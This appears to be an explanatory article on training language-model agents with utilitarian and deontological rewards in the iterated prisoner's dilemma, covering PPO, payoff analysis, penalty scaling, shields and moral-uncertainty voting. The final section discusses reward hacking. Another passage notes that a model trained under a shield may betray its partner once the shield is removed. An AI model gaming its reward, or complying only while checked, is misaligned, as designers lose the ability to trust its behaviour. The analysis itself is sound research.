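# Fine-tuning language-model agents with utilitarian and deontological rewards in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

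## The game, the training method and the two moral criteria

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further for a particular purpose. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a program gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually base the score on which answers people prefer. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead computed the reward from moral criteria written in advance, and used it to train a small language model to play a repeated game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The utilitarian criterion counted both players' points. The deontological criterion, based on the ethics of duty, penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated.

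### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each leniency for confessing. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

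Without the story, the game is a table of points. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Tennant and colleagues used these payoffs, with the model's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Model defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing just their own move.

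Repetition changes this because a player can now respond to what the other did earlier. A defection that gains a point in one round may lose more than that in later rounds. How much this matters depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know that it lasts exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in round 100, because neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Since nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do not behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no known end, except in the last few rounds.

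Game theorists often avoid the problem by giving each round a fixed probability of leading to another, sometimes called "the shadow of the future". If that probability is 90 percent, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates at first and then copies the player's last move, steady cooperation then earns an expected 30 points. Constant defection earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 13. With these payoffs, steady cooperation beats constant defection against such a partner whenever the chance of another round exceeds one third. It also beats taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of only 2 points a round. Cooperation is still not inevitable, because two players who always defect are giving best replies to each other, however long the game lasts.

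The copying strategy in this example is tit-for-tat. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the game against one another. Tit-for-tat scored the most points in both. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it answers a defection at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and its rule is easy to recognise.

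Later work has made this success look less general. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to recalculate the result under a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the tournaments, while the most successful program won 30 percent. They also point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore the partner it is playing. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, one mistake starts a long run of alternating defections. Over a long game, their average score falls to what random play would earn, which is 2 points a round instead of 3 with the payoffs above.

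These are good reasons to doubt tit-for-tat as general advice, but they matter less for Tennant and colleagues, who used it as a training partner. They wanted a partner whose behaviour was simple to interpret and which might teach a learning model about reciprocity and retaliation, and a partner doesn't need to be the best player in a tournament to do that.

### How a language model plays and learns

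Tennant and colleagues present the game to the language model as text. Each round begins with a prompt that contains the payoff table, each player's last move and the points that followed. The prompt also contains a question about which action the model would take to achieve the highest possible score, and an instruction to answer with only one of two action words, which becomes the model's move. The model sees only one previous round, so it cannot base its move on what its partner did before that.

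The prompt never mentions the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, and it labels the two moves "action1" and "action2". The game is so widely discussed that the model's training text almost certainly included it, and the researchers wanted the model to choose based on the payoffs instead of repeating a memorised answer. They penalised the model whenever it produced anything other than one of the two action words. They chose this over blocking all other words because restricting the output during training might hide undesirable behaviour.

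This text does not include the moral criterion. The model reads a request for a high score whether training rewards points, collective welfare or the avoidance of betrayal. It learns about the criterion only from the rewards that follow its answers.

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Tennant and colleagues used the rewards to adjust these probabilities with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The model plays a batch of rounds, and PPO compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward in that situation. It makes an answer more likely in similar situations if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. For example, suppose a model cooperates half the time after its partner has cooperated, and is penalized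 only when it defects. Repeated updates will make it cooperate more often in that situation.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let *r* be the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, and let *A* be the amount by which the answer's reward beat expectations. PPO maximises the average of

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ),

where "clip" holds *r* within a narrow band around 1. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the algorithm has nothing to gain from raising a successful answer beyond 1.2 times its old probability in a single update. The limit matters in a game like this one, where a reward depends partly on the partner's move and a few lucky rounds could otherwise push the model a long way.

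A separate penalty, which is standard, discourages the model from drifting too far from the original model's word probabilities, so that it keeps other abilities such as writing coherent text. Low-rank adapters, also standard, reduce the computing resources needed for training by leaving the original weights fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones, which here came to about 5 percent of the size of the original model.

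### Where the reward comes from

PPO works with any numerical reward. The simplest is the game reward, which is the points the model itself scores. It needs no further design, but it teaches the model to pursue its own interest, which is what causes the dilemma.

Most developers of language models base the reward on human preferences instead. People pick which of two answers they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Developers have used it to make models less toxic, for example.

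An intrinsic reward comes from a criterion that the designer writes down in advance. The term comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation does not depend on pay or other outside rewards. In machine learning, one example is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, which researchers have used to make agents explore. An intrinsic reward is a formula in the training program, and nothing about it has to be inside the model. It counts as intrinsic because the game does not award it.

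Tennant and colleagues prefer written criteria for moral training because they regard the values in preference data as hidden. The data reflect whoever did the rating, people's preferences are inconsistent, and collecting them is expensive. No one has to state which values the model is supposed to acquire. With a written reward, critics can read the formula and object to it.

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) arrange existing methods for giving machines moral values along a line from top-down to bottom-up. At the top-down end, engineers build in fixed rules, which are easy to inspect but hard to define for open-ended situations (what counts as "harm" to a person?) and can contradict one another. At the bottom-up end, a system infers values from examples or feedback. It can learn preferences that nobody has put into words, but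 its behavior isn't guaranteed, and it may find ways to score well that its designers never intended. Tennant et al. argue for combining the two, with people supplying the principle and the system learning from experience how to act on it.

Several methods fit that description. One uses formal logic to filter out forbidden actions before a learning agent chooses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has language models judge answers against written principles and trains on those judgments. Intrinsic rewards fall between these two because the formula is fixed, but the agent can still break the rule and receive the penalty.

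The strongest argument for written rewards is transparency, since anyone can inspect them. But inspecting a reward doesn't show what the trained network has learned, a criticism the *Hybrid Approaches* paper also makes of Constitutional AI. Tennant and colleagues are more tentative about cost, saying only that their method "might" be more cost-effective. In a matrix game it very likely is, because the payoff table already supplies the numbers that human raters would otherwise have to provide.

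Outside such games, human feedback may well have the advantage. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify the reward for each environment, while human feedback can draw on text about any subject. A designer who wanted to apply the same moral criterion to a negotiation or a medical conversation would first have to decide what counts as a payoff and which actions amount to betrayal. They hope that a model trained in one environment will carry its values into others, because all of them are presented in language, but experiments would have to test this.

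### Two theories and two formulas

Researchers used moral rewards to train other learning agents before applying them to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed earlier attempts to make learning agents behave ethically and found that researchers modified the reward function more often than any other component. Designs based on outcomes and designs based on rules were both far more common than designs based on virtues. One practical reason the reviewers suggest is that outcomes and rules are arguably easier to put into code.

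Utilitarianism is the best-known moral theory based on outcomes. *Types of Utilitarianism* defines it as the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being, and divides it into four claims: only consequences ultimately matter, well-being is what makes them good or bad, each individual's well-being counts equally, and well-being can be added up across individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarians hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, and that having made the promise has no moral weight of its own.

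Deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, deontological theories concern which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and their defenders oppose consequentialism. Many deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Immanuel Kant, the most influential figure in this tradition, derived duties from the law that a rational being gives to itself. He thought this capacity for self-government gives every person equal worth and a claim to equal respect.

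The versions used in the game are much narrower. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' points in the round. It still counts both players equally and adds up their outcomes, but it replaces well-being with points and ignores anyone outside the game who might be affected. It also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. The dilemma itself doesn't need this assumption, since each player does better by defecting in a single round either way, but adding their points together makes moral sense only if the assumption holds.

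The deontological reward is a fixed penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Tennant and colleagues chose this norm, often called conditional cooperation, because reciprocity may be essential to how cooperation evolves in human and animal societies. The penalty resembles a duty in that it depends on the act rather than the points the act produces, and it applies only to the agent's own betrayals, so the agent earns nothing by preventing someone else's. It leaves out almost everything else in deontology, since the agent has a single duty, owes it only to a partner who has just cooperated, and has no concept of why it should keep it. After a partner defects, the rule permits either move.

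A penalty also differs from a prohibition. Someone who accepts a strict duty not to betray others will not do it for any gain, whereas an agent that maximises reward will accept a penalty of 3 in exchange for a gain of 4. When the penalty is the whole reward, nothing can outweigh it, but the agent's own points can if a designer adds them to the formula. Some philosophers would accept recasting a duty as a score. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes a school of thought on which every plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form, provided that the value of an outcome may depend on whose action it is. Even if they are right, the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and a penalty smaller than the agent's possible gain does not represent a strict duty well.

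Tennant and colleagues concede in *Hybrid Approaches* that these rewards simplify morality, but argue that the philosophical theories also simplify human life and have still been useful for centuries. That is fair up to a point, but a theory of duty gives guidance in many situations, while the deontological reward covers only one. How well either reward performs is therefore not a test of the moral theory it is named after.

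Calculating the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs in every round, or a reliable estimate of them, but the deontological reward requires only the agent's current move and the partner's previous one. Tennant and colleagues see this as an advantage of the deontological reward for systems that can observe their surroundings but not what others gain or lose.

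## What each reward makes it best to do

The payoff table shows what each reward would lead to if training worked perfectly. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds the same table from two rules: a player who defects gains 1 point, and a player who cooperates gives the partner 3, whatever the other player does. Cooperating therefore leaves the model with 1 point less and its partner with 3 more, which is enough to answer most questions about what a reward favours.

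A one-step learner is the easiest agent to analyse. Its training credits each move only with that round's reward and ignores how the move affects the partner's later behaviour. The language model that Tennant and colleagues trained is probably close to this, because their program gives PPO one prompt, one answer and one score at a time.

### Four rewards and their best policies

A policy is a rule for choosing a move in each situation. Tennant and colleagues compare four rewards for valid moves:

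- The game reward is the model's own points.
- The utilitarian reward is the model's points plus the partner's points.
- The deontological reward is −ξ if the model defects after the partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. They set the penalty ξ at 3.
- The blended reward is the model's own points, minus ξ if the model defects after the partner cooperated in the previous round.

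An invalid answer is never the best choice, because it earns −6 under all four rewards, while a valid move never earns less than −3. The model gets that −3 when it betrays its partner under the deontological reward.

The next table gives the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting. A positive number means that cooperating is better.

| Reward | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Best one-step policy |
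|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation; either move after defection |
| Blended | +2 | −1 | Tit-for-tat |

The utilitarian row comes from the players' combined points, which are 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so a one-step learner should always cooperate.

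The utilitarian reward can be hard to learn from, because the partner's move also changes the total by 2. The model receives 4 whether it defects against a cooperator or cooperates with a defector. If the partner is unpredictable, it takes many rounds to separate the benefit of cooperating from the effect of the partner's choices. The deontological reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's move and the partner's previous move, which is in the prompt.

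Under the deontological reward, an agent scores −3 if it defects after its partner has cooperated, and 0 otherwise. PPO therefore gives a one-step learner no guidance on how to respond to a defection. Its response depends on how the original model behaved and on anything that carries over from training on responses to cooperation, where the prompt differs by only a few words. Always cooperating, playing tit-for-tat, and cooperating after cooperation but choosing at random after defection all earn the maximum score. Any positive penalty gives the same set of best policies, whatever its size.

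Under the blended reward, defecting is the best response to a defection, because the penalty doesn't apply and defecting earns the model 1 more point than cooperating. After the partner has cooperated, defecting still earns 1 more point but incurs a penalty of 3, so cooperating is better by 2. The best one-step policy is therefore tit-for-tat. Any penalty above 1 would give the same result, while a penalty of exactly 1 would make both moves equally rewarding after the partner cooperates.

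Tit-for-tat preserves cooperation, but it can't create it. Suppose two tit-for-tat players begin with random previous moves, as in Tennant and colleagues' training episodes. There are four equally likely starting points:

- If both players cooperated, they will cooperate in every round.
- If both defected, they will defect in every round.
- In the other two cases one player cooperated and the other defected, and they swap roles each round. Half of all their moves are cooperative.

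On average across the four cases, the players cooperate 50 percent of the time and earn 2 points a round each, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Each defects only in response to a defection, so neither betrays the other or incurs any penalty, despite the lost cooperation. Tennant and colleagues' model trained on the blended reward also cooperated about half the time.

### How much weight the partner's points need

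The utilitarian reward gives the partner's points the same weight as the model's own, which is more than this game requires. Suppose that the reward is

own points + *w* × partner's points.

A weight *w* of 0 gives the game reward and a weight of 1 gives the utilitarian reward. When the model cooperates, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, so the mixed reward changes by 3*w* − 1. Cooperation is therefore the better move whenever *w* is greater than 1/3. An equal mixture of the two counts the partner's points at half the value of the model's own, which is still enough to favour constant cooperation.

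Unlike the betrayal penalty, this kind of blend gives cooperation the same advantage after every history, so no value of *w* makes tit-for-tat the single best policy for a one-step learner. The learner should always defect when *w* is below the threshold and always cooperate when it is above. For the best move to depend on the partner's conduct, the reward must depend on it too.

Psychologists and economists studied such weights long before anyone applied them to language models. In psychology, a person's social value orientation is how much they care about others' outcomes relative to their own. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) expresses it as an angle whose cosine is the weight on a player's own outcome and whose sine is the weight on the other player's. The tangent, which is the second weight divided by the first, is *w*. In the game studied here, cooperation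 becomes the better move at about 18 degrees, well below the 45 degrees that represents equal concern for both players.

Game theorists have derived the same threshold in a different way. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the players' combined payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome a Nash equilibrium. It is calculated by dividing a player's gain from abandoning that outcome by the group's loss. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point and lowers the combined payoff from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

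A weight of 1/2 on the combined payoff is equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on the partner's points, because the combined payoff includes the player's own points. Adding half of it gives a player 1.5 times their own points plus 0.5 times the partner's, and 0.5 divided by 1.5 is 1/3.

Willis and colleagues have the players exchange real rewards. Each player agrees in advance to keep a share *s* of its points and give the rest to the other. In this game, if each keeps less than three quarters, cooperating is better for both players whatever the other does. At exactly three quarters, each player keeps three quarters of its own points and receives a quarter of its partner's, so the ratio is again 1/3.

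These three results agree as a matter of algebra, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence, but the agreement does let a designer apply results from one literature to another. An exchange of rewards changes what the players actually receive and needs an agreement that binds them both, whereas an intrinsic reward lets a designer train one model to care about its partner while the partner remains selfish. Willis and colleagues object that self-interested agents may have no good reason to adopt such motives. This matters for independent agents deciding how to behave, but less for a developer who chooses the reward. The developer still has to consider that partners might exploit the model.

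The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Axelrod's tournaments gave 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gains 2 points and lowers the partner's payoff by 3, so *w* has to exceed 2/3 for cooperation to be the better choice. A weight of 1/2 would produce constant cooperation in Tennant and colleagues' game, but in Axelrod's a one-step learner with that weight would defect on any partner it expected to cooperate.

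In more complicated games, no simple formula gives the threshold, so researchers have to find it by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained small neural networks with PPO in games where agents gather food on a map and can exhaust or neglect a shared resource. They began with selfish agents and gradually increased the share of reward that the agents exchanged. In one seven-player game, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent valued another agent's reward at a third of its own, and 540 when this weight was two fifths. Results also varied much less between runs at the higher weight, so the threshold may be fairly sharp even when cooperation is a matter of degree.

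All of these schemes add up points and ignore how evenly the players share them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines a weighted sum like the one above with a preference for equal outcomes. In the extreme case, only the worse-off player's points count. Cooperating with a cooperator then raises the lower score from 0 to 3, but cooperating with a defector reduces it from 1 to 0. The learner therefore does best by matching the move it expects from its partner, and mutual defection becomes stable again.

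A reward for equality alone has the same weakness. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) also uses the term "social value orientation", but defines it as a target for how rewards are divided. Agents receive an intrinsic reward based on how far the actual division is from that target. An agent whose target is equal shares therefore gets the same intrinsic reward whether both players get 1 point or both get 3. The utilitarian sum ignores inequality, but it is higher in the second case, at 6 points instead of 2.

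### Learning that looks beyond the current round

A one-step learner on the game reward should always defect. A learner that also counts later rounds may do better by cooperating, depending on its partner. Let δ be the weight a learner gives to a point in the next round relative to a point now. A one-step learner has δ = 0, and a learner that weights both rounds equally has δ = 1.

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now earns the learner 1 point less than defecting, but it makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which adds 3 points to the learner's score whatever it does then. The net gain is 3δ − 1, so even an entirely selfish learner should cooperate if δ is greater than 1/3. The earlier comparison of steady cooperation with constant defection gave the same threshold for the chance of another round. This calculation also covers every policy that mixes cooperation and defection, because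 each move against tit-for-tat has the same delayed effect. If δ is above the threshold, a learner that has just defected should cooperate in the next round, even though the partner will defect in that round.

The partner weight and the time horizon have the same threshold because both give the learner a reason to care about the same 3 points. With a positive *w*, those points count immediately because they go to the partner. With a positive δ, they count because tit-for-tat returns the favour. The two can also work together. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now is worth

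(3*w* − 1) + δ(3 − *w*),

where the second part is the value of the partner's cooperation in the next round, which brings the learner 3 points and costs the partner 1. A learner with *w* = 0.2 should defect if it considers only the present round. It should cooperate if it values the next round at more than one seventh of the present one.

This also holds in a finite game, because tit-for-tat is a fixed program and isn't affected by the backward reasoning that undermines cooperation between two rational players. In a five-round game where tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, a selfish learner that counts every round equally does best by cooperating four times and defecting in the last round. That earns 16 points, compared with 15 for constant cooperation and 8 for constant defection.

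Tennant and colleagues' selfish model learned to defect against tit-for-tat. They describe this as a classic Nash equilibrium, but constant defection is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if the learner places little value on the next round. Their result is what one would expect from a one-step learner. It doesn't show that self-interest leads to defection in repeated play, because a selfish learner with a longer horizon should have learned to cooperate with the same partner.

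A longer horizon doesn't replace a moral reward when the partner always cooperates. Such a partner never retaliates, so a selfish learner does best by defecting every round, for 4 points instead of 3, however much it values the future. The blended reward subtracts 3 points for each betrayal, which leaves 1 point for defecting and makes cooperating the better choice. Against tit-for-tat, a selfish learner with δ above 1/3 already does best by cooperating, and the penalty doesn't change its best policy.

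### When a penalty becomes a price

The blended reward's penalty for betrayal is finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. If every payoff were multiplied by ten and the penalty stayed at 3, mutual cooperation would earn each player 30 points, and betraying a cooperator would earn 40, or 37 after the penalty. Betrayal would then earn 7 points more than cooperation, and the best one-step policy would change from tit-for-tat to constant defection.

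Multiplying the payoffs by ten doesn't change what the other rewards make it best to do, because only the blended reward combines points with a penalty on a separate scale. Constant cooperation still maximises the combined points, and the pure deontological reward doesn't include points. The threshold for *w* stays at 1/3, because the points a player gives up by cooperating and the points the partner gains are both ten times larger. Apt and Schäfer prove more generally that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the selfishness level unchanged.

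In practice, the penalty could easily be too small. While choosing their settings, Tennant and colleagues tried payoffs from 0 to 100 as well as from 0 to 4, and they kept the combination that gave the most stable training. If the payoffs were 25 times larger and the penalty stayed at 3, it would be far too small to outweigh a gain of 25. Their program also rescales rewards during training, but this can't correct the imbalance because it divides the payoffs and the penalty by the same number.

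The seriousness of the objection depends on what the larger numbers represent. If the designer has only changed the units, say from dollars to cents, the model faces the same moral choice and should behave the same way, so the change in policy is a calibration error. If ten times as much is really at stake, the objection turns on whether a large enough gain can justify breaking a duty. Someone who holds that the duty is absolute will say it can't. Threshold deontologists allow a duty to be broken when keeping it would be catastrophic, which resembles a finite penalty. But they usually have in mind catastrophes for other people, whereas the blended reward lets the model's own profit override the duty.

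#### Scaling the penalty

The simplest fix is to tie the penalty to the payoffs, for example by setting it at three times the most a player can gain from a betrayal. The penalty would then be 3 in the original game and 30 in the larger one, and tit-for-tat would remain the best one-step policy in both.

For a learner with a longer horizon, the penalty must also outweigh any later advantage from betrayal. If payoffs range from 0 to 4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the total values of two courses of action can differ by at most 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 points. A penalty above 40 would therefore rule out betrayal against any partner, although much smaller penalties are enough against most.

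Making the penalty larger than any possible gain works when the designer knows the largest gain, but an agent that negotiates contracts or manages money may face stakes that no one foresaw. Setting an enormous penalty to be safe can also interfere with learning. If the penalty is 1,000 and the program rescales the rewards, a difference of 1 point in the game becomes tiny, and the model may take a long time to learn from it.

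#### Constraints

Another approach is to limit how often the agent may break the rule and let it maximise its points within that limit. A common way to do this is to have the training program raise the penalty while the agent betrays its partners too often and lower it when the agent stays within the limit. If the payoffs became ten times larger, the penalty would keep rising until betrayal was no longer worthwhile. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of betrayal and doesn't need to guess the penalty that will produce it. However, the limit is guaranteed only in situations that come up in training, because no program adjusts the penalty once the model is finished.

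A shield is stricter because it checks each move before the agent makes it and blocks any that would break the rule. A reliable shield makes betrayal impossible whatever the stakes, but the model may not learn to avoid it. If the shield changes every attempted betrayal into cooperation, the model receives the same reward whichever move it chose, so training gives it no reason to prefer cooperation. If someone later removes the shield, the model may betray its partner at the first opportunity. Tennant and colleagues avoided restricting the model's output during training for a similar reason.

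*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that constraints and shields can guarantee compliance without producing lasting habits, and that fixed rules work badly in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. Their proposed design still begins with a filter that enforces rules the agent must never break, then chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on outcomes. They have not tested this design, but a filter combined with a trained aversion to betrayal seems safer than either alone.

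Despite their appeal, constraints also seem to be less common in this field than multiple objectives. Vishwanath and colleagues' review of machine ethics and reinforcement learning lists three papers that use constrained or safe reinforcement learning and 13 that train agents on several objectives at once.

#### Ranked objectives

A designer can also rank the objectives strictly, so that the agent first minimizes betrayals and uses its own points only to choose among the policies that tie. In the one-step game, this produces tit-for-tat at any reward scale. The agent has to cooperate after cooperation to avoid a betrayal, but after a defection neither move counts as one, so it defects to gain the extra point. Because the designer doesn't have to set how many points a betrayal is worth, this method is the closest of these to a strict prohibition.

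A strict ranking of objectives causes difficulty when actions have uncertain results, because the second objective counts only when actions tie exactly on the first. If one action carries a 0.1 percent risk of betraying someone and another carries a 0.2 percent risk, the agent has to choose the less risky action, however much the other would achieve. The matrix game avoids this problem because the model knows exactly which moves count as betrayal. In other settings, the designer would have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which brings back a trade-off between duty and gain.

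Ghasemi and Crowley favour keeping the objectives separate and unranked because a single number can conceal the trade-offs between values. Here, that would narrow the choice by ruling out cooperation after the other player defects, which loses a point and satisfies no duty. Someone would still have to choose between tit-for-tat, constant defection and mixtures of the two.

### Combining moral theories in one agent

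The same problem of scale arises when a designer wants an agent to follow more than one moral theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers an agent whose designer isn't sure which theory is right. The designer gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results.

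The utilitarian and deontological rewards don't conflict in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After the opponent cooperates, both are higher for cooperating than for defecting. After the opponent defects, the utilitarian reward is still higher for cooperating, while the deontological reward is the same either way. Always cooperating is therefore the best policy for any credence in utilitarianism above zero.

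The two rewards can conflict in Chicken, another game in Tennant and colleagues' experiments. Both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 1. Suppose the partner cooperated in the last round and will do so again. Defecting raises the total payoff from 4 to 5 but incurs the penalty of 3 for betrayal. The weighted sum favours defecting only if the designer's credence in utilitarianism is above 75 percent. If all payoffs are ten times larger, a credence of about 23 percent is enough, so the agent's behaviour can change even if the designer's moral beliefs don't.

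Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarian and deontological rewards share a common scale. They propose that each theory's influence should depend on the credence given to it, not on the size of its rewards. They test two voting systems designed to achieve this.

The first method, Nash voting, trains a separate voter for each theory. Each voter has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program multiplies each voter's votes by the credence of its theory. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on a simple version of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people by diverting a trolley towards one bystander. When there was only one decision, both voters used their whole budget on their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. With three options, Nash voting also did not select a compromise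 that was reasonably good according to both theories.

The second system, variance voting, doesn't allow strategic voting. For each theory *i*, the program estimates *Q*ᵢ, the total future value of an action according to that theory. It subtracts the average value of the available actions, μᵢ, and divides by σᵢ, which measures how much the actions typically differ in value. It then chooses the action with the highest total of

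credenceᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ.

In the trolley experiments, this system responded to the number of people at risk and sometimes chose the compromise.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that their methods could also balance rewards unrelated to moral uncertainty, and the blended reward is a natural candidate. Suppose that points and the duty not to betray have equal weight, and that the partner cooperated in the previous round half the time. For a one-step learner, defecting is always 1 point better, and dividing by σ turns this into a vote of 1 for defecting. The penalty produces a vote of about 1.4 for cooperating if the partner has just cooperated and no vote if the partner has just defected, so the learner plays tit-for-tat. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the votes and the policy stay the same.

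This corrects for a change of units, but a large enough payoff can still make betrayal the better choice. If only one round in a hundred offers ten times the usual payoffs, σ for the points rises only slightly, and the scaled incentive to defect in that round is about 7. The duty's scaled incentive against defecting is still 1.4, so the model does best by betraying its partner when the stakes are unusually high. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition would still need a constraint or a strict ranking.

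Adding an option that no theory supports can also change the decision under variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the trolley problem a "doomsday" action that was by far the worst choice under both theories. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases stopped diverting the trolley. The new action had increased the spread of the utilitarian values more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing by σ weakened the utilitarian vote on the original choice.

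Nash voting didn't have this problem, but no system can avoid every flaw. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule without an element of chance must let a single voter decide everything, choose an option when every voter prefers another, or let an irrelevant option affect the result. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore don't recommend one system for all purposes, and they expect the right choice to depend on the theories and the setting.

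## How each criterion can be satisfied or exploited against its purpose

An agent that learns the best policy for its reward may still earn the full moral reward without the conduct the reward was meant to encourage, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. Or it may behave as intended while a partner exploits its principles. In *Hybrid Approaches*, Tennant and colleagues suggest that writing moral values explicitly into the reward can reduce reward hacking. An agent can also game a reward based on another model's judgement, but the utilitarian and deontological rewards are short formulas that anyone can check for loopholes by hand. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, and others follow from their payoff tables by arithmetic.

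### Cooperating with a partner who never does

Suppose a utilitarian agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who defects in every round. If the agent cooperates, the partner gets 4 points and the agent gets 0, so the utilitarian reward is 4. If the agent defects, both get 1, so the reward is 2. The agent therefore does best by cooperating in every round, and after 100 rounds the partner has 400 points and the agent has none. The agent is following its criterion exactly, so this isn't reward hacking.

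A utilitarian could reasonably defend this outcome if the partner would defect whatever the agent did, since the agent gives up 1 point a round to give its partner 3. But a selfish partner who adapts has no reason to cooperate with an agent that never retaliates, because defecting earns 4 points a round instead of 3. The total then stays at 4, when mutual cooperation would make it 6.

Retaliating against a defection lowers the players' total payoff for the round from 4 to 2, while regaining the partner's cooperation raises it from 4 to 6. So retaliation is worthwhile by the utilitarian criterion if the rounds of mutual cooperation it restores outnumber the rounds of retaliation. A one-step learner can't learn this, because the benefit comes in later rounds.

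A deontological agent is vulnerable instead because its rule permits self-defence but doesn't reward it. Both moves score 0 after the partner defects, so an agent that happens to keep cooperating is never penalised, while its partner earns 4 points a round by defecting. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) found that selfish learners ended up exploiting both utilitarian and deontological agents in every run.

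The obvious fix is to make cooperation conditional, for example by adding the agent's own points to the betrayal penalty. The agent then gets 1 point a round against a permanent defector instead of 0. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to mutual cooperation afterwards. They showed in theory and in experiments that such agents can maintain cooperation, even in games more complicated than those defined by a payoff table.

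A designer could also make retaliation compulsory by penalising cooperation after a defection. Tennant and colleagues mention punishing defectors as a norm that researchers have yet to test. This rule would stop a permanent defector from exploiting the agent in every round, but it would also count forgiveness as a violation.

An agent that cooperates conditionally has to judge its partners correctly. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated society of eight agents run by language models. When the agents couldn't see one another's moral type, those that cooperated with everyone survived in all four runs. Reciprocal agents survived in only two, and sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. Four runs are too few to establish the size of this disadvantage, but the same mistake could occur wherever a partner's conduct is hard to interpret.

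### Equal totals and unequal shares

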